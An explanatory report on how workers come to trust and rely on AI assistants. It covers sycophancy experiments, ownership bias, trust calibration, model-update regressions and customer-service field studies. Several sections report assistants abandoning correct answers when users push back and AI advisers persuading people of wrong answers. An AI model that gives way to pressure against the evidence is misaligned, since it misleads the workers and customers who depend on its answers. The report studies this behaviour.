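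Nobody appears to have repeated the study on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Their advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, because after coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This suggests that flooding workers with statistics, as the AI did at BCG, would still work. But the experiments were persuasion contests, so they don't show that a newer assistant would start trying to persuade a worker who was only checking its answer.

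### How often do assistants give up correct answers?

Researchers have tested newer models much more thoroughly for giving in to users. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. After each model answered a question, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. If the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

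On plain facts, the models ended up adopting the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a model needed one clue to refute the user and 48.0% when it had to combine 12 or 16.

Most of these concessions did not involve giving up a correct answer. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could not. Yang and colleagues call the second case deference, because the model has no verified answer of its own and follows the only party that sounds certain. When they reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer on any of the reasoning problems. By analogy, an assistant with the refund policy in front of it should resist a support agent who misremembers the limit. It is more likely to go along with an analyst's mistaken forecast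 that rests on a dozen assumptions, which the analyst will also struggle to check.

Other studies report higher rates, partly because they apply different kinds of pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had users assert false counter-claims. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tried several persuasion techniques over multiple turns. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tests spatial and physical reasoning, included a condition that only asked the model for its final answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small open-weight models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

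| Study | Pressure on the model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong answer pushed three times, hard puzzles the model can solve | 3.5% |
| Lee | "Are you sure?", with room for a full reply | 3.6% to 19.7%, depending on model and test |
| *Geometric Parrots* | Request for a final answer | 12.8% of items for GPT-5.6 Sol, near zero for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 |
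| *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* | False counter-claim | 13% to 27.5% (18% for OpenAI's o3) |
| *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* | Evidence-based arguments for a wrong answer, closed models | 40.9% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figure makes the rest of the table harder to interpret. The model's answers were unstable even though nobody had disagreed with it, and a study without such a control will count some of that instability as sycophancy.

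The wording of the challenge also affects the answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared objections that name an alternative answer with objections that don't. In small open-weight models, naming one made the model 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to end up with the user's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also cite an older experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" That figure is a poor guide to 2026 models, but asking "I thought it was 30 days, are you sure?" is still riskier than asking only "Are you sure?"

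### When does a challenge improve the answer?

A challenge can also prompt the assistant to correct a mistake. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, the closed models that abandoned 40.9% of their correct answers also accepted 85.8% of valid corrections. An assistant that never changed its answers would keep its mistakes along with its correct answers.

The arithmetic is the same as for the reviewer of the 100 drafts, except that the assistant now reviews itself: a challenge helps only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it abandons right ones. One of Lee's models, Qwen3-4B, got 66.0% of a set of multiple-choice questions right. After the challenge it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. If it had started at 85% with the same two rates, challenging every answer would have cost about five points. (The rates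 do vary. On an easier test, where it started at 85.9%, the model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and gained 3.9 points.)

A worker doesn't know these rates. She sees only whether the answer changed. Lee's figures for Qwen3-4B on the harder test imply the following for every 100 questions:

- The model keeps 57 right answers and abandons 9.
- It corrects about 15 wrong answers, and 19 stay wrong, though it may have swapped some of those for a different wrong answer.

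The answers the assistant kept were therefore right at least 75% of the time, compared with 66% before the challenge. Its new answers were right at most 62% of the time. So an answer deserves a little more trust if the assistant keeps it when challenged. If the assistant changes its answer, that is a reason to look the matter up rather than accept the new one.

The length of the reply makes a large difference. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the challenge no longer improved accuracy. A worker who demands a quick yes or no may lose most of the benefit. She also needs to read past the opening, because a model that begins by conceding may still keep its answer. Another model Lee tested, OLMo 2 7B, began about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers on the same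 test.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found almost no benefit from asking again. The study used 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, had answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. Further asking fixed two of the answers, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75 to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but a worker who knew the answer wouldn't need to ask. More usefully, in a related test, giving the model a retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67 to 76% of such errors, while a sentence that lacked it fixed at most 12% by the study's main scoring method.

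The two results probably differ because the studies used different questions and formats. Working through a problem again can expose a slip in reasoning, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Lee's models also had only four options, so a model that dropped a wrong answer and picked another at random would be right a third of the time. An internal support question about this year's expenses limit is more like Tran's trivia. If the assistant doesn't have the current policy, asking it to think again won't help, but pasting in the relevant paragraph might.

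### More confident in its own answers

Assistants can also be more confident in an answer because it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The same answer appeared sometimes in the assistant's own earlier message and sometimes in the user's. Six open-weight models were more confident when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For GPT-5.2 the gap was 8 to 22 points.

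The researchers call this ownership bias. They tested all four options for each question, so the answer presented as the model's own was often one it would never have chosen. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

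This is compatible with sycophancy. A sycophantic model ought to favour the user's answer, but in these prompts the answer was just part of the exercise, and the user never claimed to believe it. A model could well be overconfident about its own answers and still give way when a person insists on a different one.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The prompts differed in wording as well as in who gave the answer. At least one version asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Three of the four options were always wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would improve calibration on this test, even if it did nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

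### Fresh sessions and neutral wording

When a user asks "Are you sure?" in the same chat, two effects distort the assistant's reply, and neither depends on whether the answer is right. Having the answer in its own earlier message inflates the assistant's confidence, while the doubt implied by the question pushes it to concede.

A new session with neutral wording should weaken both. The worker could paste in the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is correct and why. She shouldn't say "I think", which invites agreement, or mention that a colleague has doubts. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) supports this approach. It found that models were more likely to accept a rebuttal when it came in conversation than when they were asked to judge the competing answers neutrally.

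She could also leave out the proposed answer. Yang and colleagues recommend asking the question on its own, or asking the assistant to compare candidate answers without indicating a favourite. If the second session produces a different answer, at least one of the two is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same model is likely to have the same knowledge gaps, and Tran's new chats corrected none of the 81 errors.

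If a worker pastes the old answer into a new session, it is probably better to leave out the argument for it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions in three forms. Performance fell by 34% in relative terms when the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written for the wrong answer, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two forms. Copying the assistant's whole explanation may therefore make the model more likely to accept a wrong answer.

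Most of this is inference from experiments on questions with short, checkable answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether ownership bias affects more subjective, open-ended writing, which would include most customer replies and many analysts' summaries. Yang and colleagues used no system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant) and warn that tools and memory may also change the results. Memory is a particular problem for rechecking an answer in a fresh session, because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could bring the old answer with it. None of these experiments measured whether workers who recheck this way accept fewer mistakes.

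## Do users learn from experience how reliable an assistant is?

A worker who can't tell whether a particular answer is correct might still learn, over several months, which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. To do this, she has to use the assistant repeatedly, and its errors have to recur in a kind of task she can recognise. She also needs ground-truth feedback, which means finding out after a decision whether the answer was correct.

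In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which they decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. A player who always accepted the advice would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents. To make money, players had to learn where the AI failed (on blue squares, say) from the result shown after each choice. They found this easier when the pattern of failures involved few features and had no exceptions.

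Office assistants rarely fail in a neat pattern, so people guess where they will be reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people predict where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' strengths did not follow the pattern people expected. An employee who has seen an assistant explain a tax rule clearly may expect it to apply the rule correctly to her own case, which is a different task.

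### Five conversations with an adviser

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scaled-down Earth. Students got about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

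In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the adviser persuaded 95% of them if it had been right all four times before, 80% if its record was mixed, and still 61% if it had been wrong all four times. In the second experiment, another 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no measurable difference. It persuaded 90% after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after being wrong every time.

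The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also compared conversations to one-line hints that named an answer without giving reasons. This time the fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so anyone who followed the adviser gave up a right answer.

| Share who adopted the adviser's wrong answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
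|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't mean that people prefer an adviser who is always wrong.

The top row shows that students relied more on the adviser with the better record, which is consistent with good calibration. But the adviser was wrong on this question, and its good record made students about three times as likely to accept the mistake. Students had learned from feedback how often the adviser was right, but this did not help them spot the mistake. A worker whose assistant has been reliable for months is in a similar position when it makes its first serious error.

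On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the adviser's record changed students' reliance on hints about as much as their reliance on conversations. Students may have learned whether the adviser was worth following without building rapport with it. Conversation also made the adviser more persuasive. But its reasoning carried some information, which people would miss if they read only an assistant's answer. In the first four rounds without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them, students who could discuss its answer switched to it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%.

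### Trust comes first and errors reduce it

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who received feedback came to rely more on a reliable adviser and less on unreliable ones. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust an adviser more as it proved itself, but they found something closer to the opposite. In the first conversation of the first experiment, participants sided with the always-right adviser in 80% of disagreements, the half-right one in 77% and the always-wrong one in 56%. By the fourth conversation, with feedback, those rates were 95%, 54% and 35%. In the second experiment, without feedback, none of the three rates changed systematically.

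The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Across all the conversations, they ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The AI already had an advantage in the first round, when it won 83% of disagreements and human advisers won 50%. After a perfect record, the AI won 90% of disagreements in the last round, which was not a significant increase. A later comparison that accounted for how often the adviser was arguing for the truth did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. After a half-right record, the AI won 55% of disagreements in the last round. Human advisers' records barely mattered, as they won 51% of final disagreements after a perfect record and 45% after a half-right one.

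The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. They argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, which was the opposite of their own in about half the conversations. Even when they were assigned the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a worker would trust an assistant over a colleague who knows the subject.

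The other limits matter as much for offices. The first three experiments used students with an average age of about 21, who earned nothing extra for being right. Everyone had their five conversations in one sitting. The researchers told the models (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) to argue a side whether or not it was true, so the results can't show what preference tuning does. Companies also wouldn't keep an assistant that was always wrong. Real assistants give a worker much less to learn from. For example, one that is right 95% of the time will give twenty right answers in a row more than a third of the time.

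### Noticing errors without being told

The students without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four rounds of the second experiment, which used questions they felt sure about, they accepted the always-right adviser's answer in 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong adviser's in 53%. Afterwards they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often, but they followed it just as readily on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If that carries over to work, a support agent who corrects the refund limit in one of the assistant's drafts may accept the next draft as easily as before.

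Whether people notice errors also depends on what they already know. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to give in to a true argument than to a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Employees who ask an assistant about a policy because they don't know it are probably closer to the 50% group.

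People did become more sceptical in a separate study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, started about 13 points more persuasive than human persuaders, who earned money when they succeeded, but then lost about one point per question. DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the humans and lost 0.8 points per question. For both models, the decline was statistically clear only when they argued for wrong answers, as it should be if users are calibrating their trust.

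Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers complied less with Claude's later arguments after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Their compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Compliance with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation.

The quiz takers had money at stake and twice as many questions as the students, and either difference could explain why they generalised from an error when the students didn't. Or they may have tired of the models' style, which was more repetitive than the humans' by an automated count. These analyses were exploratory, so the explanation is uncertain. The learning was also slow. On the fitted trend, Claude was still about four points more persuasive than a human at the tenth question, after arguing for wrong answers about half the time.

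### After a fabricated answer

Ryser and colleagues asked ChatGPT users how encountering fabricated answers had affected their trust. About half (49%) said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some people had expected errors from the beginning, so unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean a failure to learn.

Those who did change mostly changed what they used the assistant for. Some went back to ordinary web searches for facts, or kept ChatGPT as a supporting tool but stopped using it as a source. Many checked answers more carefully for university or professional work and accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. One person considered it fairly safe to have ChatGPT shorten their own writing, since they could reject a result they didn't like.

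Some respondents said they always verified the assistant's output, then admitted that they relied on its summaries of other people's documents without question. Another had used it to summarise many texts and lost trust only when the survey showed an example of a fabrication. That person had never noticed the problem in their own use, although a false summary could have gone undetected at any time.

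In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20, and participants undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable. They may have bid low partly because they had to write the prompts and doubted their own skill. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complicated ones, so the number of errors seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the diagrams.

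Studies that follow users for longer disagree about the direction of change:

- In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust in the coding assistant Copilot more often rose after a first try and fell after extended use.
- *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed office staff at a US state transport department through an eight-week pilot. Average trust barely moved, though it fell among some of the early enthusiasts, and staff came away with a more differentiated view of what the tool was good for.
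- *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed users in three waves and found that they rated AI as more reliable over time.
- The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

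These findings describe changes in trust or use but don't compare them with the assistant's accuracy, so they can't show whether people were moving closer to a level that fits that accuracy. Experienced programmers may hand over more work because they have learned what the agent can do, the agent has improved, or they have stopped checking its work.

### When work supplies the answer

If learning depends on feedback, the important difference between tasks is how soon the worker finds out that an answer was wrong. In these invented examples, that delay varies more within each job than between jobs.

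| When the error comes to light | Customer service | Internal support | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | Steps to restart a router, with the customer still in the chat | Instructions for joining a video call | A database query that fails to run |
| After weeks or months | A promised refund that the finance team refuses | An expense claim filed under the wrong category | A sales forecast for the next quarter |
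| Possibly never | A wrong explanation that the customer accepts | A leave entitlement stated too low, which the employee never questions | A contract summary that omits a clause nobody looks up |

Feedback that arrives late is also harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes usually have several causes. A forecast may miss because the assistant used the wrong growth rate or because a competitor cut its prices, and by then the analyst may not remember which figures came from the assistant. A customer's thanks can't replace feedback from outcomes, because they show that the customer liked the reply, which is much the same signal that preference tuning already rewards.

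Feedback, where it exists, also corrects over-reliance better than under-reliance. An agent who sends a wrong draft may eventually get a complaint, but an agent who deletes a right draft and writes her own reply will probably never find out that she wasted her time.

The tasks in the top row carry a further risk. An employee who gets thirty good answers about her laptop has evidence that the assistant is good with laptops. She may then also trust its answer to her first question about parental leave, where she has no such evidence and may never get any. The firm would have to supply the missing feedback, for example by having someone who knows the rules check a sample of answers.

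### When the model changes

Even a worker who has learned an assistant's weaknesses can lose the benefit when an update changes them. Halfway through the game with the defective objects, Bansal and colleagues raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players' scores improved when the new version made no new kinds of error, but when it did, they scored worse than players who had received no update, because they kept trusting the AI in cases where it now failed.

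The same thing could happen with the hundred tickets from earlier, where the assistant got 58 of 60 delivery replies right and 27 of 40 refund replies. Suppose a reviewer has learned this pattern, so they skim the delivery replies and correct every error in the refund replies. Customers get 58 + 40 = 98 correct answers. An update then brings the assistant to 54 right on deliveries and 38 on refunds, which raises its overall accuracy from 85% to 92%. If the reviewer carries on as before, customers get 54 + 40 = 94 correct answers, four fewer than before the update, even though the assistant is more accurate overall.

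Updates to current models can introduce new errors even when overall accuracy improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had successive models judge how well documents matched a search. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but got 5.7% of the items wrong that the older model had got right. Small updates can also remove behaviors that staff rely on. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o released about three months apart in 2024, and found the later one 14% less likely to mention customer support information. Large losses were almost twice as common for things the prompt had not explicitly asked for.

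Workers can't easily tell which answers an update has made wrong, and software may not be much help in identifying them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals, available while a model is answering, that would identify the newly wrong answers, and found none that worked in every case. Developers can reduce these errors by penalizing them in training. Bansal and colleagues found, with much simpler prediction models, that this could preserve more of the old right answers with little loss of accuracy, though preserving all of them reduced accuracy more.

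An update can also make learned distrust obsolete. Someone who stopped asking ChatGPT for references after it invented one in 2024 had good reason to distrust that model, but she is probably using a newer one now. As long as she avoids asking for references, she won't find out whether the newer model also invents them.

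## How do customer service agents come to rely on suggested replies?

Customer service has some of the best records of how people rely on AI at work, because the chat software logs both what the assistant suggested and what the agent sent. In a typical case, a customer complains that a jacket hasn't arrived. The assistant reads the message and the order, then tells the agent that the parcel is late and drafts a reply offering to contact the courier. The agent can send the draft with one click, edit it first, or ignore it and write her own. She often has two or three chats open, so checking a draft can keep another customer waiting.

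Two large field studies have tracked how customer service agents use suggested replies. Both involved assistants that are now old, and neither was designed to measure trust.

### A software company's support desk

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses. The data cover 1,636 agents with access to the assistant. Their employer, a large software company, introduced it gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people could run the training sessions and licences were limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. The study compared each agent's work before and after they got access, using colleagues without the assistant to account for changes that affected everyone. Managers chose who went first, which could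 have skewed the findings, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT from about two years before ChatGPT. The supplier trained it on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. The supplier then used a process resembling RLHF to favour replies that showed empathy, linked to suitable technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. This counts as preference tuning, though with a narrower aim than in a general chatbot. The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a situation, which presumably spared agents some of its worst ones.

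Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Chats became shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed on average. The weakest fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour. The strongest fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

Agents also saved more time on unfamiliar problems. Chats became 15% shorter on the topics an agent had encountered least often and 10% shorter on those encountered most often. Suggestions therefore help agents most on the topics where they are least able to check them.

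Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured adherence as the share of suggestions that an agent copied or typed out in very similar words. It averaged 38%, and the middle half of the monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%. It also rose over time:

- The third of agents who were most sceptical in their first month followed fewer than 20% of suggestions. By the fifth month they followed just over half, about the same as the most willing third.
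- Agents with more than a year's experience began at 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. That gap also closed within about five months.
- Adherence was similar at all levels of skill, and the best agents increased theirs as quickly as the rest.

Agents may have followed more suggestions because they found them useful. Those who followed the most suggestions in their first month became nearly 25% more productive, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. This explanation fits the best agents less well, because they gained little and the quality of their work fell somewhat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been relying on the assistant too much. A skilled agent has less reason to write a better reply when the suggested one is adequate.

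Pay may have encouraged agents to rely on suggested replies. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of an agent's income, and the bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and the resolution rate. An agent may therefore benefit from sending an adequate reply quickly, even if the customer would have preferred the kind of reply the agent used to write.

### When the assistant went down

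An agent who works faster with an assistant may have learned from it, or may only be sending the replies it suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because the software sometimes failed for minutes or hours. Normally, 30 to 40% of chats received no suggestions. One morning in September 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose to almost 100%.

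During outages, agents who had used the assistant for a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months handled chats faster even without suggestions. This suggests that they had not only been passing on suggestions, because they would then have returned to their old speed, or become even slower if their own skills had faded. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the beginning, but not among those who had followed few, even after long access.

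This is reasonable evidence that agents learned something, but it concerns only speed. The researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the problem. An agent who has memorised the assistant's usual answer to a payroll question will reply quickly even if the answer is wrong.

The estimates are also noisy. Chats were 15 to 25% shorter during outages than before the rollout, but only 10 to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant is very unlikely to have made agents faster, so the outages probably coincided with easier chats. Outages also provide no evidence on whether agents had become better at spotting bad suggestions, because agents received no suggestions during them.

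### Four weeks at Taobao

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 5,940 agents on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. The agents had less than a year's experience and handled refunds, exchanges and other problems after a sale. Of these, 2,895 had an assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024, and the rest did not. The average chat lasted just under eight minutes, compared with about 40 at the software company.

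Alibaba built the assistant on its Qwen language models and trained it on Taobao's service chats, order details and customer information. Ni and colleagues don't describe a preference-tuning step, so the experiment can't show how one would affect agents' reliance on the assistant.

Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, sending it unchanged in 17.1% and editing it in 4.4%. About 18% of the agents with access never used the assistant, while 6% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, unedited use rose steadily and edited use stayed flat. Agents may have learned that the suggestions rarely needed changes, or they may have stopped looking for changes to make, and the logs can't be used to tell which.

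Ni and colleagues also divided agents into fifths by the ratings customers had given them before the experiment.

| Agents by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Effect of access on ratings (scale of 1 to 5) | Effect of access on repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | No clear change |
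| Third | 21.9% | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth | 18.0% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Strongest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

The weakest agents used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest and gained the most from it. The software company study found no such gap in adherence between skill groups. But the two studies measured skill and use differently, so it is hard to say whether the agents themselves behaved differently.

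Alibaba surveyed agents five months later and received 834 replies. Two-thirds said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, and only 9% when work was light. In the experiment's logs, however, agents were about 0.6 percentage points less likely to use a suggestion for each additional chat they had open. Being busy isn't quite the same as having many chats open, but the discrepancy is another reason not to treat workers' accounts of their reliance as a record of it. Of the 35 top-ranked agents who wrote comments, about half raised concerns about accuracy.

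### Higher ratings, same number of repeat contacts

On average, access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It raised customer ratings by 0.042 points. That looks tiny partly because most chats didn't involve the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate the effect of actual use by dividing the effect of access by the amount of use that access produced:

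$$\frac{0.042}{0.228} \approx 0.18.$$

An agent who went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would therefore gain about 0.18 points.

Access to the assistant had no measurable effect on whether customers came back with the same problem, which happened within three days after 38% of chats. The estimated effect was zero, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have detected a change of half a point.

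Ni and colleagues attribute this to the assistant giving agents no new powers. Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same, so agents could explain a refund sooner and more clearly but couldn't approve one that the rules forbade. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a similar result in an earlier experiment with 138 agents at another company. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and customers' mood generally improved, but barely among those with repeat complaints. Those complaints came from faults such as recurring delivery problems, which a better message couldn't fix.

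A rating, like a customer's thanks, reflects whether the customer liked the reply, not whether it worked. Customers also rated only about 15% of the Taobao chats. Repeat contacts are a better measure of whether the answer was right, but they can miss errors, because a customer who believes a wrong explanation may never come back. They can also make a correct answer look wrong, as when a customer returns to ask about a refund that is already on its way.

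The assistant also led customers to write shorter messages, send fewer pictures and reply more often with a simple "okay". Ni and colleagues see this as a sign that agents were taking the lead. With fewer pictures, agents could miss a mistaken diagnosis that a photograph of the wrong item might have exposed. But the rate of repeat contacts was flat, so there is no sign that this happened often.

### Why adherence is not calibration

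Neither study recorded whether each suggestion was right, so we can't count the four outcomes as the reviewer of the 100 drafts could. Without those counts, we can't tell whether 38% adherence reflects distrust or whether the rise to 50% reflects growing trust.

Suppose 70 of 100 suggestions are right, and two agents each use 40 of the 100. The first uses only right ones. The second picks without reading and uses 28 right and 12 wrong. Both have an adherence rate of 40%, but only the second has accepted any errors. If both rates later rise to 50%, the increase alone doesn't show whether either agent has become better or worse at choosing.

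An agent may also leave a suggestion unused without rejecting it, because she had finished typing before it appeared or preferred to offer the same solution in her own words. Conversely, at the software company, an agent who wrote almost the same reply without looking at the suggestion would count as having followed it. Some agents may also use suggestions because they feel they have to. *Customer Service Representative’s Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), based on interviews with 13 call-centre workers at a power company, found that AI eased typing and memorising but added other burdens, including compliance.

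An appendix to the Alibaba paper comes closest to a test of calibration. At the end of each chat, agents recorded the type of problem, such as a refund or an exchange. Ni and colleagues compared this with the type the assistant had identified, which they inferred from keywords. Agents used the suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two problem types matched and 19.1% where they did not, so they were somewhat selective, but the difference was small.

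Given the overall rate of 21.5%, these figures imply that about a third of all suggestions, and about 30% of those that agents used, didn't match the agent's record. Some of the mismatches were generic lines such as "How may I help you?" or wording that the keywords missed, so these percentages aren't error rates.

The measure also misses real errors. Refunds made up about 77% of the problems, so a suggestion could easily name the right category and still propose the wrong remedy. And if an agent accepted a wrong diagnosis and then recorded it as the problem, the mistake would count as a match. So the appendix shows that agents paid some attention to whether a suggestion fitted, but not how many bad ones they sent. It's also unclear whether agents could have learned to choose better, since neither study shows how often they found out whether the suggestions they used were correct.

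### Why did the best agents do worse?

Both studies found that quality fell among the strongest agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them, or tempted them to send an easy reply instead of thinking of a better one. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led these agents to leave customers waiting while handling other chats.

Their evidence for interrupted chats comes from message times. They estimate that if one of the strongest agents went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat, she would spend 27% more time away in other chats (a borderline significant result) and take 9% longer to reply. The delays occurred after the assistant's part was finished, while the agent was carrying out the solution and confirming it with the customer. Repeat contacts within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points, with no clear increase after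 that. A customer who writes again within ten minutes has probably been left waiting, whereas a wrong promise about a refund would often take longer to discover.

The software company's data also fit this account. Its best agents handled slightly more chats per hour, although each chat took as long as before, so they must have been working on more chats at once.

But the interruptions look far too small to explain the fall in ratings. In the chats before the experiment, each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of time away went with a rating 0.224 points lower. The 27% increase is about 0.24 units, so it predicts a loss of

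$$0.224 \times 0.24 \approx 0.05 \text{ points}.$$

On the same basis, with the assistant used in every chat, Ni and colleagues estimate a loss of 1.5 points. The link between time away and ratings is only a correlation and may understate the harm, but it would have to understate it by a factor of nearly 30.

There is little evidence that merely having suggestions on the screen distracts agents. Ratings did not measurably change among agents who had access to the assistant but never used it. That test combined agents of all skill levels, though, and the best agents may be easier to distract.

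It is harder to rule out that the strongest agents put in less effort. Typing time across all agents did not fall, but that is little evidence about the strongest fifth or how much thought went into their replies. Ni and colleagues find little support for over-reliance, because the strongest agents used suggestions much less often than the weakest and were about as selective as everyone else. But an agent who accepts few suggestions can still accept bad ones. Her service can also get worse without over-reliance, if she sends a suggestion that is correct but plainer than what she would have written.

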